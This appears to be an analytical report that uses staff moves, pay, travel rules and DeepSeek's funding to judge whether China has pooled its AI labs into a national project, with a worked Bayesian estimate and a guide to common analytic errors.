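Continued poaching between rival labs would be strong evidence against a large transfer of staff to the state. A fall in poaching would be weaker evidence for one, because generous stock options, a shortage of money or the waiting period for classified staff could also keep people in their jobs.

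### Poaching and pay

In November 2026 凤凰网 published an incomplete count of more than 100 moves by senior AI staff in the past year at the big technology companies and the six best-known model start-ups. ByteDance's Seed team alone had lost nearly 70 technical staff, nearly 30 of them to the same Chinese company. The article does not name it, but Tencent is the most likely, since it hired the heads of Seed's visual research and visual AI platform.

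Money is a better explanation than a state-ordered transfer for why thirty specialists left one lab for the same organisation. An insider at a large model company told 智能涌现 that the company was copying ByteDance's data operation job by job and could double the pay of anyone who joined.

智能涌现 dates the nearly 70 departures from Seed to 2025, before the first report of travel approval in May 2026. But senior staff have kept moving since then. Wu Tian, the Baidu vice-president who also held a post at a national laboratory, left in late October after almost 20 years and joined Sany, an industrial group. In November, a leading researcher on Tencent's Hunyuan models left after less than nine months.

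One recent move fits a pooled effort better. Liu Jing led post-training (the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant) for Baidu's Ernie models. Liu left soon after Wu and joined Zhongguancun Academy, a publicly backed institution in Beijing. One openly reported job change is weak evidence, and Liu may have just wanted to do research. The evidence would be stronger if specialists from Alibaba or Moonshot followed.

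This much movement is normal for the industry. In *AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026), a headhunter describes three waves of migration in three and a half years. Companies first poached staff from Baidu, then from the six start-ups, and later from labs such as Alibaba's. The poaching began about two years before anyone reported travel limits on AI staff, and the limits do not seem to have ended it.

Pay has risen quickly. Allen said that anyone offering a core DeepSeek researcher less than 20 million yuan a year (about $3 million) would be outbid. According to 智能涌现, ordinary researchers at the big companies now regard 2 million yuan as the minimum, twice last year's figure, and some doctoral interns earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day.

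High pay alone is a poor test. If the state had quietly removed 50 of the 200 pretraining leaders, companies would bid even more for the other 150. Knowing who is bidding is more useful, and the reported bidders are companies competing with each other. Headhunters earn more when people move and salaries rise, so their talk of a frenzy deserves some scepticism, while the named departures are easier to check.

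### Departures from Qwen and DeepSeek

Lin Junyang's departure from Alibaba's Qwen team is probably the most revealing case. Lin resigned on 4 March 2026 and began setting up a company about two months later. Investors valued it at $2 billion before it had a product or a public name, according to 凤凰网. Sequoia China and Gaorong each put in $100 million, and Tencent added $20 million. Qwen's head of post-training left around the same time as Lin.

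Lin had no employer for those two months, so a state project that wanted someone with experience of training frontier models could have recruited Lin without taking anyone from a company's current work. Officials may have approached Lin and been turned down, but nobody seems to have reported an approach. The state-run China Daily covered what was presumably Lin's launch as business news in *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026).

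Others who founded companies this year include Hu Han from Tencent's Hunyuan, Huang Wenhao from ByteDance's Seed and Zeng Xinxun from Moonshot, according to *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026). Most such founders build agents, robots or video tools rather than general-purpose models, so frontier training is losing experienced people to commercial startups.

Researchers who left DeepSeek mostly went to established companies. Luo Fuli moved to Xiaomi, Wang Bingxuan to Tencent and Ruan Chong to DeepRoute.ai, all between November 2025 and January 2026, according to 冯. In April 2026 Guo Daya, a main author of the R1 paper, joined ByteDance's Seed to help lead its work on agents.

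Reports of staff leaving DeepSeek have almost stopped since its first outside funding round, which it completed by June. Bloomberg's report on travel approval came out only weeks earlier, so the timing is consistent with the state having stopped staff from leaving. Officials had also reportedly told headhunters in 2025 to leave DeepSeek alone.

Share options seem a better explanation than a travel rule, which would not stop an engineer from joining ByteDance, while options that lose their value on resignation might. 冯 reports that important and long-serving employees received large grants in a company that has a few hundred people and is worth more than 500 billion yuan. DeepSeek's investors also have reasons not to hire its staff. Tencent, which had hired Wang, is now one of DeepSeek's largest outside shareholders. People can still leave, and Allen said in November that a core member of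 DeepSeek had recently left to start a company, the first to do so.

DeepSeek is also recruiting publicly. In June it said it wanted to at least double the size of every department, and it advertised 33 categories of job. In September it had about 150 openings for engineers to build servers and computing systems for agents, and in October it was urgently looking for product managers. *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reported in May that the head of its new agent team came from the trading firm Jane Street. If the state were sending a lab people from rival companies, the lab would have less need to advertise, and its security officers would probably object to so many newcomers.

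### New entrants and new models

Companies from other industries are still starting to train models. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, published in October 2026, compares the game developer miHoYo to Epic Games, the phone maker Xiaomi to Apple, and the food-delivery firm Meituan to DoorDash. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that LongCat-2.0, which Meituan released in June, has 1.6 trillion parameters and is the largest Chinese model trained on domestic chips.

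These companies need the same specialists and chips as a national project would. A government trying to concentrate both would have good reason to discourage a food-delivery company from using them, though it might tolerate newcomers during early planning.

On the other hand, Allen has seen far fewer vacancies this year for work on general-purpose models. A pooled effort might also produce that drop. But Allen reported rapid growth in vacancies for robotics, video generation and "world models", which simulate physical surroundings, with new companies opening such jobs almost every week. Companies seem to be moving their money to newer fields, while a few rich newcomers still think a general-purpose model is worth the cost.

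The labs also continue to release models separately. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in late July, and that Alibaba's Qwen team previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model soon afterwards. A core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 joined Moonshot this year and is listed among K3's authors, so rivals still gain expertise by hiring each other's staff. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro by late November. MiniMax presented its M4 model on 6 December.

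Releases are a slow indicator, because a model that comes out in November depends on work that began months earlier. These releases are good evidence that the labs still had working teams in the summer, but weaker evidence about the autumn. Vacancies and resignations would reveal a transfer of staff sooner.

### Who pays DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek's fundraising shows who employs its researchers and what they would lose by leaving. The first round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Founder Liang Wenfeng supplied 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the national AI fund 1 billion, according to 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. Jiang (2026) explains in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang kept control.

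The second round was larger. In October TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) put it at no less than 80 billion yuan. By 20 November the reported total had risen to about 105.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The investors' joint vehicle owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. State-owned China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of the vehicle's money, giving it an indirect stake of roughly 1.3 per cent in the company. That stake is too small for China Mobile to decide where researchers work, although officials have other ways to put pressure on Liang.

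The researchers therefore still work for a private company controlled by its founder. Their options are valuable only if DeepSeek does well as a business, and the company reportedly hopes to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027 at the earliest. A state project that took over DeepSeek's core team would put the value of those options at risk and damage an investment that state companies had just made.

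Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." In May, he told investors that a shortage of computing power limited the size of DeepSeek's models, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). He put DeepSeek's supply at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed the leaked transcript of that meeting, according to Feng (2026) in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. But institutions that invested in the company told a Chinese newspaper it was genuine, according to 李 and 温 (2026) in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*.

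If DeepSeek were hosting a national project, it should have access to other labs' chips, and its founder, Liang, would have less reason to complain. His complaint is only mild evidence against such a project, because he was raising money in May and the second round has since given DeepSeek far more to spend. But MiniMax is also short of chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's founder gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. The two rivals therefore do not appear to be sharing a large supply.

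### Could the competition be a front?

The number of staff moves cannot rule out a small project, because labs could keep competing for staff while the state quietly withdrew a core team. If organisers took 30 of the 200 pretraining leaders, three from each of ten companies, the extra departures would not stand out among the more than 100 senior moves that already happen each year.

Where people go is more informative. Those who join a rival or found a company soon appear in a product launch or funding announcement, while those who join a secret team would not appear anywhere. A secret team might also leave several labs looking for the same kind of rare specialist in the same month, with no known departures to explain the vacancies. Reports from August to November seem to include no such cluster, though journalists would hear about one only if somebody told them.

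Rival recruiters would probably be the first to notice if important staff became unavailable. The same insider account describes a company that identified the ten most important people at a competitor and offered each of them either a job or help finding investors for a start-up. If three of the ten became unreachable, or refused every offer without a visible reason, the recruiters would wonder why. They might not tell a newspaper, but an analyst with good contacts among headhunters could ask.

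The state could take staff unnoticed more easily from ByteDance than from any other company. An employee told 智能涌现 that Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the entire other team. The state could therefore borrow one team without delaying any products. For ByteDance, this makes vacancies and missing people much better evidence of a transfer than release dates.

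A front would also need many people to cooperate or not know about it. If officials had already planned to remove DeepSeek's best people when Liang stressed the team's stability to investors in May, he was either misleading the investors or unaware of the plan. Both are possible, but each makes the secret harder to keep as the team grows.

### Coordination or consolidation without a transfer

State investors could also coordinate the labs without anyone changing employer. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism", in which the government supplies energy, computing power and training, and companies compete using what it provides. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, stresses that Beijing has little control over that competition. More than thirty provincial governments back their own preferred companies, and the labs poach each other's staff.

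If the labs were coordinating, their job advertisements would show them dividing up the work. One lab might stop recruiting for video while another gave up pretraining, and labs with the same state shareholders might stop hiring from each other. At present the labs duplicate each other's work. ByteDance hired Guo to help lead its work on agents in April, and DeepSeek began building its own agent team in May. The investors' reluctance to poach from DeepSeek is only weak evidence of coordination, because it protects one company and has an obvious financial motive.

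A third possibility is that one company absorbs most of the talent simply by paying for it. Liang told investors that China has too many companies building general-purpose models and that their number will certainly shrink, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). If one company were absorbing the talent, the hiring data would show it gaining people from every rival and losing few of its own. The rivals would stop advertising for pretraining staff, and pay would eventually level off as fewer companies made offers.

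Tencent comes closest so far. It has hired heavily from ByteDance's Seed team, and in July it put all its model research under Yao Shunyu. But it is also losing senior people, including the former head of its multimodal models, who began the exit process in November. ByteDance also recruits from its rivals, and a few Seed specialists have gone to Alibaba.

If one company did win the competition for staff, a pooled national effort would lack only an authority to assign them. The state could then get most of the benefits of pooling by directing that company. Hiring data could no longer separate the two explanations, so an analyst would have to look at who appoints the company's research leaders and sets their goals.

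## Weighing the signs, with a worked example

Travel limits are slight evidence for a national training effort, and open competition for staff is evidence against one. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to combine them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before considering a new sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the sign is if a pooled national effort exists, divided by how probable it is if none exists.

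Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* explains the rule with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and sick patients are three times as likely as healthy ones to turn a tongue depressor black. Multiplying 1:4 by 3:1 gives odds of 3:4, so three in seven patients with a black tongue depressor, or 43 per cent, are sick. A black result triples the odds of sickness, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

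The CIA tried the rule on questions of war and peace in the 1960s and 1970s. In an example from Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges that the minister would say this with probability 0.99 if an attack were planned and 0.80 if not. The chance of an attack rises only to 12 per cent, because the minister would probably have said this anyway.

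### Choosing a starting probability

The starting probability should come from what people knew about Chinese AI policy apart from the signs being weighed. Raising it because of the travel limits, and then multiplying by the likelihood ratio for those limits, counts the same evidence twice. Two analyses from 2025 are useful for setting it because they came out before Bloomberg's first report on travel approval.

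Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues for a high starting estimate. He traces the goal of AGI through official documents, from a 2017 plan that named AI with strong generalisation as a research target to a 2025 plan with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to coordinate the development of general and industry-specific models. Johnson concludes that China has tied research and deployment into a "single, state-directed project".

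The system Johnson describes leaves engineers with their employers, even though that phrase sounds like a pooled national effort. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to put breakthroughs to use. Some evidence even shows officials spreading money around. A contest in Anhui province attracted more than 300 project teams, and some winners could get subsidies for setting up there. When the city of Beijing called for pooling in 2023, it meant computing power. Someone could accept everything Johnson says about the Party's aims and still doubt that it is moving staff between labs.

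In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a debate between an imaginary Believer, who thinks China is racing towards AGI, and an imaginary Skeptic. They first disagree about what China's top leaders meant in 2023 when they called for the development of 通用人工智能. The Believer takes the term to mean human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that it can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that an article in the party newspaper soon explained it as software that can do several tasks.

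They also disagree about money and chips. The Believer cites a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. The Skeptic points out that the programme also covers robots, new materials and biomanufacturing, and that an earlier AI "megaproject" had paid for dozens of small studies. The Skeptic also says that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, and that a government that believed AGI was close would have gathered them together.

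ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case and found "no centralized push", though it warned that the debate reflected only conditions at the time. Some of the Skeptic's points are now outdated. According to the debate, no major start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek, whose value nobody knew. Investors now value Moonshot at about ten times that. But private money on this scale also gives the state less reason to take over the labs. A later Brookings article, *China is running multiple AI races*, is closer to the Skeptic's view and describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress".

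Even a serious state push for AGI might not need DeepSeek's engineers. CSET describes a project in Wuhan where researchers are testing AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings. A state institute started the project with Huawei and a local development zone.

Neither Johnson nor ChinaTalk gives a probability that China is pooling staff. A reader persuaded by Johnson might start at 10 per cent, and one persuaded by the Skeptic at 1 per cent. The example below starts between these, at 3 per cent. A fairly low figure seems reasonable because China's nuclear programme and chipmaking project both began in fields where the country had no successful companies to disrupt.

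Experts often disagree by more than this. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk describes how six CIA analysts estimated the chance of a Soviet attack on China in September 1969. Their first answers ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Fisk used Bayes' rule to combine each analyst's ratings of individual events, and for five of the six the result was lower than the analyst's own running estimate. No attack came, but one crisis cannot prove that the method forecasts better. Fisk was more confident that it helped people find out why they disagreed. For example, one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing as irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign that war would not happen.

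### Working through the numbers

The probabilities in this example are illustrative guesses. The question is whether a pooled national effort exists now, under the strict definition that requires damage to the labs' own projects.

| Evidence | Probability if pooled | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 0.0309 | 3.0% |
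| Travel approval for lab staff | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.0420 | 4.0% |
| Travel approval for families | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.0630 | 5.9% |
| Open competition for staff | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.0099 | 1.0% |
| Hypothetical: confirmed report of staff from three rival labs in one state-run team | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.497 | 33% |

A probability of 3 per cent means odds of 3 to 97, or 0.0309. Travel approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or 1.36, which raises the odds to 0.0420. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, so 0.0420 ÷ 1.0420 gives 4.0 per cent. Each later row starts from the odds in the row above.

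The same calculation is easier to picture with 10,000 imaginary versions of China, of which 300 have a pooled national effort and 9,700 do not. Staff need approval to travel in 285 of the 300 and 6,790 of the 9,700. Their families need it too in 171 of those with a pooled effort and 2,716 of those without one. Of these, about 26 with a pooled effort and 2,580 without one still have open competition for staff. The hypothetical report would appear in about 13 of the remaining versions with a pooled effort and 26 of those without one, so about one in three of the versions that match all the evidence would have a pooled effort.

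Officials who had gathered the country's best researchers would almost certainly control their travel, so the first figure is 0.95. But the Chinese state often limits travel by people with valuable knowledge, so 0.70 is a reasonable guess if it only wants to prevent leaks. The two figures are slightly further apart for limits on families, though officials had already tried a similar rule on relatives of rare-earth specialists.

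Open competition counts for much more than either travel rule, because a pooled effort should have disrupted it. The probability of seeing open competition despite a pooled effort is 0.15, which allows for an effort that began only recently or is hidden behind companies still competing in public. Without such an effort, nothing would stop the labs from competing, so the probability is 0.95.

Nobody has published a report like the one in the last row. The chance of seeing one is put at 0.50 if a pooled effort exists, because journalists could easily miss a secret team, and at 0.01 if none exists, because rival labs would rarely send staff to the same state-run training team for any other reason. Even after such a report, there would be a two-in-three chance that no pooled effort existed, because the earlier evidence made one so unlikely.

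### How much the guesses matter

People who start from different probabilities will still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

| Starting probability | After both travel rules | After open competition | After the hypothetical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% | 3.4% | 64% |
| 30% | 47% | 12% | 87% |

The three existing signs together multiply the odds by 0.32 in every row. Someone who began at 30 per cent should therefore think a national project much less likely than before, but still far more likely than the Skeptic does.

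The 0.15 for open competition is the least certain figure, because nobody knows how well a small team could hide. Taking 30 people from ten companies might not visibly affect recruitment. If the figure were 0.50, the three existing signs would almost cancel out, leaving a 3.2 per cent chance of a pooled effort. The hypothetical report would then raise that chance to 62 per cent. Even with the same starting point, a cautious analyst could reasonably put the chance anywhere from 1 to 3 per cent on the existing evidence.

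Replacing 0.15 with zero would be a mistake, even if a pooled effort in the strict sense must damage competition. Schweitzer warns that a single zero makes the final probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Outsiders can also misjudge how healthy the competition is.

The 0.01 in the last row needs the same scrutiny, because a source might mistake a joint security review for a training team. If the chance of such a mistake were 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and the probability would reach only 9 per cent. An analyst who saw the report should therefore find out whether the team was training a model, and who had sent the engineers, before looking for more stories about travel.

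### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count one source several times. inews24 in South Korea, the American edition of Sing Tao Daily, InternetUA and 吳 all retold the same Bloomberg report on families. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of the four articles would give a probability of 17.5 per cent, whereas counting the report once gives 5.9 per cent. Fisk avoided this mistake by merging duplicates before anyone rated them. For instance, if one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe and another listed a contact between American and Soviet officials, the combined list would show a single event.

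Two real events can also overlap as evidence. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, gives the example of a large country that threatens its small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. If the threats have already convinced an analyst that the large country will at least apply heavy pressure, the troop movements are weaker evidence of an invasion than they seem, because they are almost as likely without an invasion as with one.

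Similarly, once officials require executives to get approval for travel because they fear leaks, extending the rule to families is a small step whether or not a national project exists. The 0.40 in the example should therefore apply to a China that already limits executives' travel. If the ratio for families were 1.1 instead of 1.5, the two rules together would give 4.4 per cent.

Ignoring the baseline can distort the estimate even more. Even if a national project would certainly bring travel limits, their existence is strong evidence of a project only if such limits are rare without one. Travel approval alone would raise the probability of a project from 3 to 37 per cent with a baseline of 0.05, but only to 4 per cent with the more realistic 0.70. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) compares this kind of evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which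 illness it is.

A lack of news reports is some evidence against a secret project, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose a secret team had a 70 per cent chance of staying out of the news for a year, and that if there were no team, the chance of no such report would be 99 per cent. A year without a report should then lower the probability of a team from 3 to 2.1 per cent. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer makes a similar point about deception, that a lack of evidence is not enough to rule out something an opponent has hidden well.

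A lack of news about a project is at least as likely when there is no project, so it cannot be evidence of a secret one, though some people will treat it that way. Silence about particular people can be more informative. If twelve known researchers stop appearing in their labs' papers, an analyst can ask how often that happens for ordinary reasons.

The last error is to count both a merger of the labs and continued competition between them as signs of a national project, by calling the competition a front. Opposite outcomes cannot both be strong evidence for the same claim. If a pooled effort would leave competition open with probability 0.15, it would visibly reduce competition with probability 0.85. In the example, the chance of a visible reduction without such an effort is 0.05. A visible reduction would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 17 and would raise the probability of a pooled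 effort from 5.9 per cent to 52 per cent. If someone instead puts the chance that a pooled effort would leave competition open at 0.9, the ratio falls to 2 and the same reduction would raise the probability only to 11 per cent.

Even 17 is probably too high, because competition could also collapse if the labs ran out of money or one company hired most of the experts. Looser arrangements, such as one company coordinating several labs for the state, should have their own probability. Otherwise, analysts would gradually start counting evidence of loose coordination as evidence of a merged training team without noticing.

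Detailed stories make all of these errors more tempting. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of the same book, Heuer warns that building a detailed scenario makes the event easier to imagine, which makes it seem more likely. Anyone who has spent a week working out how Beijing might hide thirty engineers should return to the starting probability they wrote down.

### Which personnel patterns deserve most weight

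The ratios in this table are rough judgements. They apply when a reliable source has confirmed the pattern, and would be much lower for a single anonymous report.

| Pattern | Rough likelihood ratio | Innocent explanation to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff from three or more rival labs train one model in a state-run team | Over 20 | An openly shared research project, or a security review described as training |
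| One authority issues written assignments to staff at several labs | Over 20 | Short loans for testing or writing standards |
| Staff from several labs receive false identity papers or may not leave a site | Over 20 | Separate military contracts at each company |
| Experienced model trainers disappear from several labs within a few months, and their projects stall | 5 to 20 | A start-up that has not announced itself, or a shortage of money |
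| Five people from at least two rival labs acquire the same new state affiliation within six months | 5 to 20 | A public hiring drive |
| Researchers need official permission to move between Chinese labs | 5 to 20 | Rules for classified staff, or protection for one company |
| State contracts bring home specialists with complementary skills but name no employer | 2 to 5 | A new institute that fears American scrutiny of its recruits |
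| One senior researcher joins a state laboratory | 1 to 2 | An ordinary job change |
| Families need approval to travel | 1 to 2 | Fear that executives will emigrate |
| Researchers need approval to travel | 1 to 2 | Protection of technical secrets |
| A founder may not leave the country | About 1 | An investigation into a deal or a suspected offence |

The strongest patterns all concern what people do inside China. They are also the hardest to observe, so an analyst will usually have to rely on the patterns in the middle of the table. The innocent explanations for those patterns are fairly easy to check, because a public hiring drive leaves advertisements and a new start-up eventually needs investors.

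Patterns in the middle can be strong evidence together if they come from separate sources and have separate causes. Two independent signs with ratios of 8 would together multiply the odds by 64, more than the hypothetical report would. But if twenty researchers left their labs for the same new institute, their disappearance from company papers and their new affiliations would both reflect that one move, and an analyst should count them once.

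### When to reassess

Heuer recommends deciding in advance which future events would change a judgement. This makes it harder to explain them away when they happen. Any of these should prompt a fresh look at all the evidence:

- A reliable source confirms one of the first three patterns in the table.
- Two patterns with ratios of 5 to 20 appear within six months, from independent sources.
- Several leading labs cancel or postpone their next models at the same time, without a shortage of money or chips to explain it.
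- The state starts moving the labs' chips into one centre while leaders begin to speak of AGI as an urgent national task. ChinaTalk named a similar combination as a possible sign of change.

Evidence against a national project should count too. If a researcher known to need travel approval resigned and openly joined a rival lab, that would suggest officials were controlling the person's travel but not their work. A single case should lower the probability of a national project only a little, since such a project would not need everyone on the list.

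A reassessment should also discard old evidence. Zlotnick points out that a hypothesis about a government's current policy changes with the date, because governments change their minds. Soviet leaders said in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, and even if they were being honest, a later decision could have made that false. The labs' summer model releases lose value as evidence for the same reason. Schweitzer's group therefore periodically dropped older evidence and recalculated from a fixed span of recent events.

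Some events could lead to a national project without being evidence that one already exists. If the United States sharply tightened its chip controls, Beijing would have more reason to pool its chips, but the tighter controls would not show that Beijing had already done so. For such cases, Zlotnick suggests supposing the odds were even before the news and asking what they would be after it. An analyst who answers 3 to 2 can then multiply their actual prior odds by 1.5.

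### The costs of a false alarm and of a miss

The probability needed to justify acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing a real project would be nine times as harmful as responding to an imaginary one, acting is worthwhile above a probability of 10 per cent. If the two mistakes would be equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. In general, the threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm of both mistakes.

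A false alarm could do harm. A government that believed China had merged its labs might rush its own AI projects, cut back on safety testing or treat Chinese-born researchers as suspects. Some of those researchers would leave for China, and Beijing might respond to a foreign crash programme by actually merging its labs. Officials also learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms.

A miss could do more harm than a false alarm, though it is harder to picture. Other governments might negotiate over AI safety with companies that no longer controlled the most capable Chinese model. They would also have less time to prepare for a model whose abilities nobody outside the project had tested. Zlotnick's examples of what a warning system is meant to catch were Pearl Harbor and the 1950 invasion of South Korea. Both came suddenly, after long periods in which predicting no change had usually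 been right.

Different responses therefore need different thresholds. Having one analyst compare author lists and talk to recruiters takes so little work that it makes sense even at 1 per cent. At 33 per cent, a government should try hard to find out who works in the reported team, and it might quietly prepare in case the report is true. A public accusation or a rival national programme would be much harder to reverse, so either should wait for stronger evidence.
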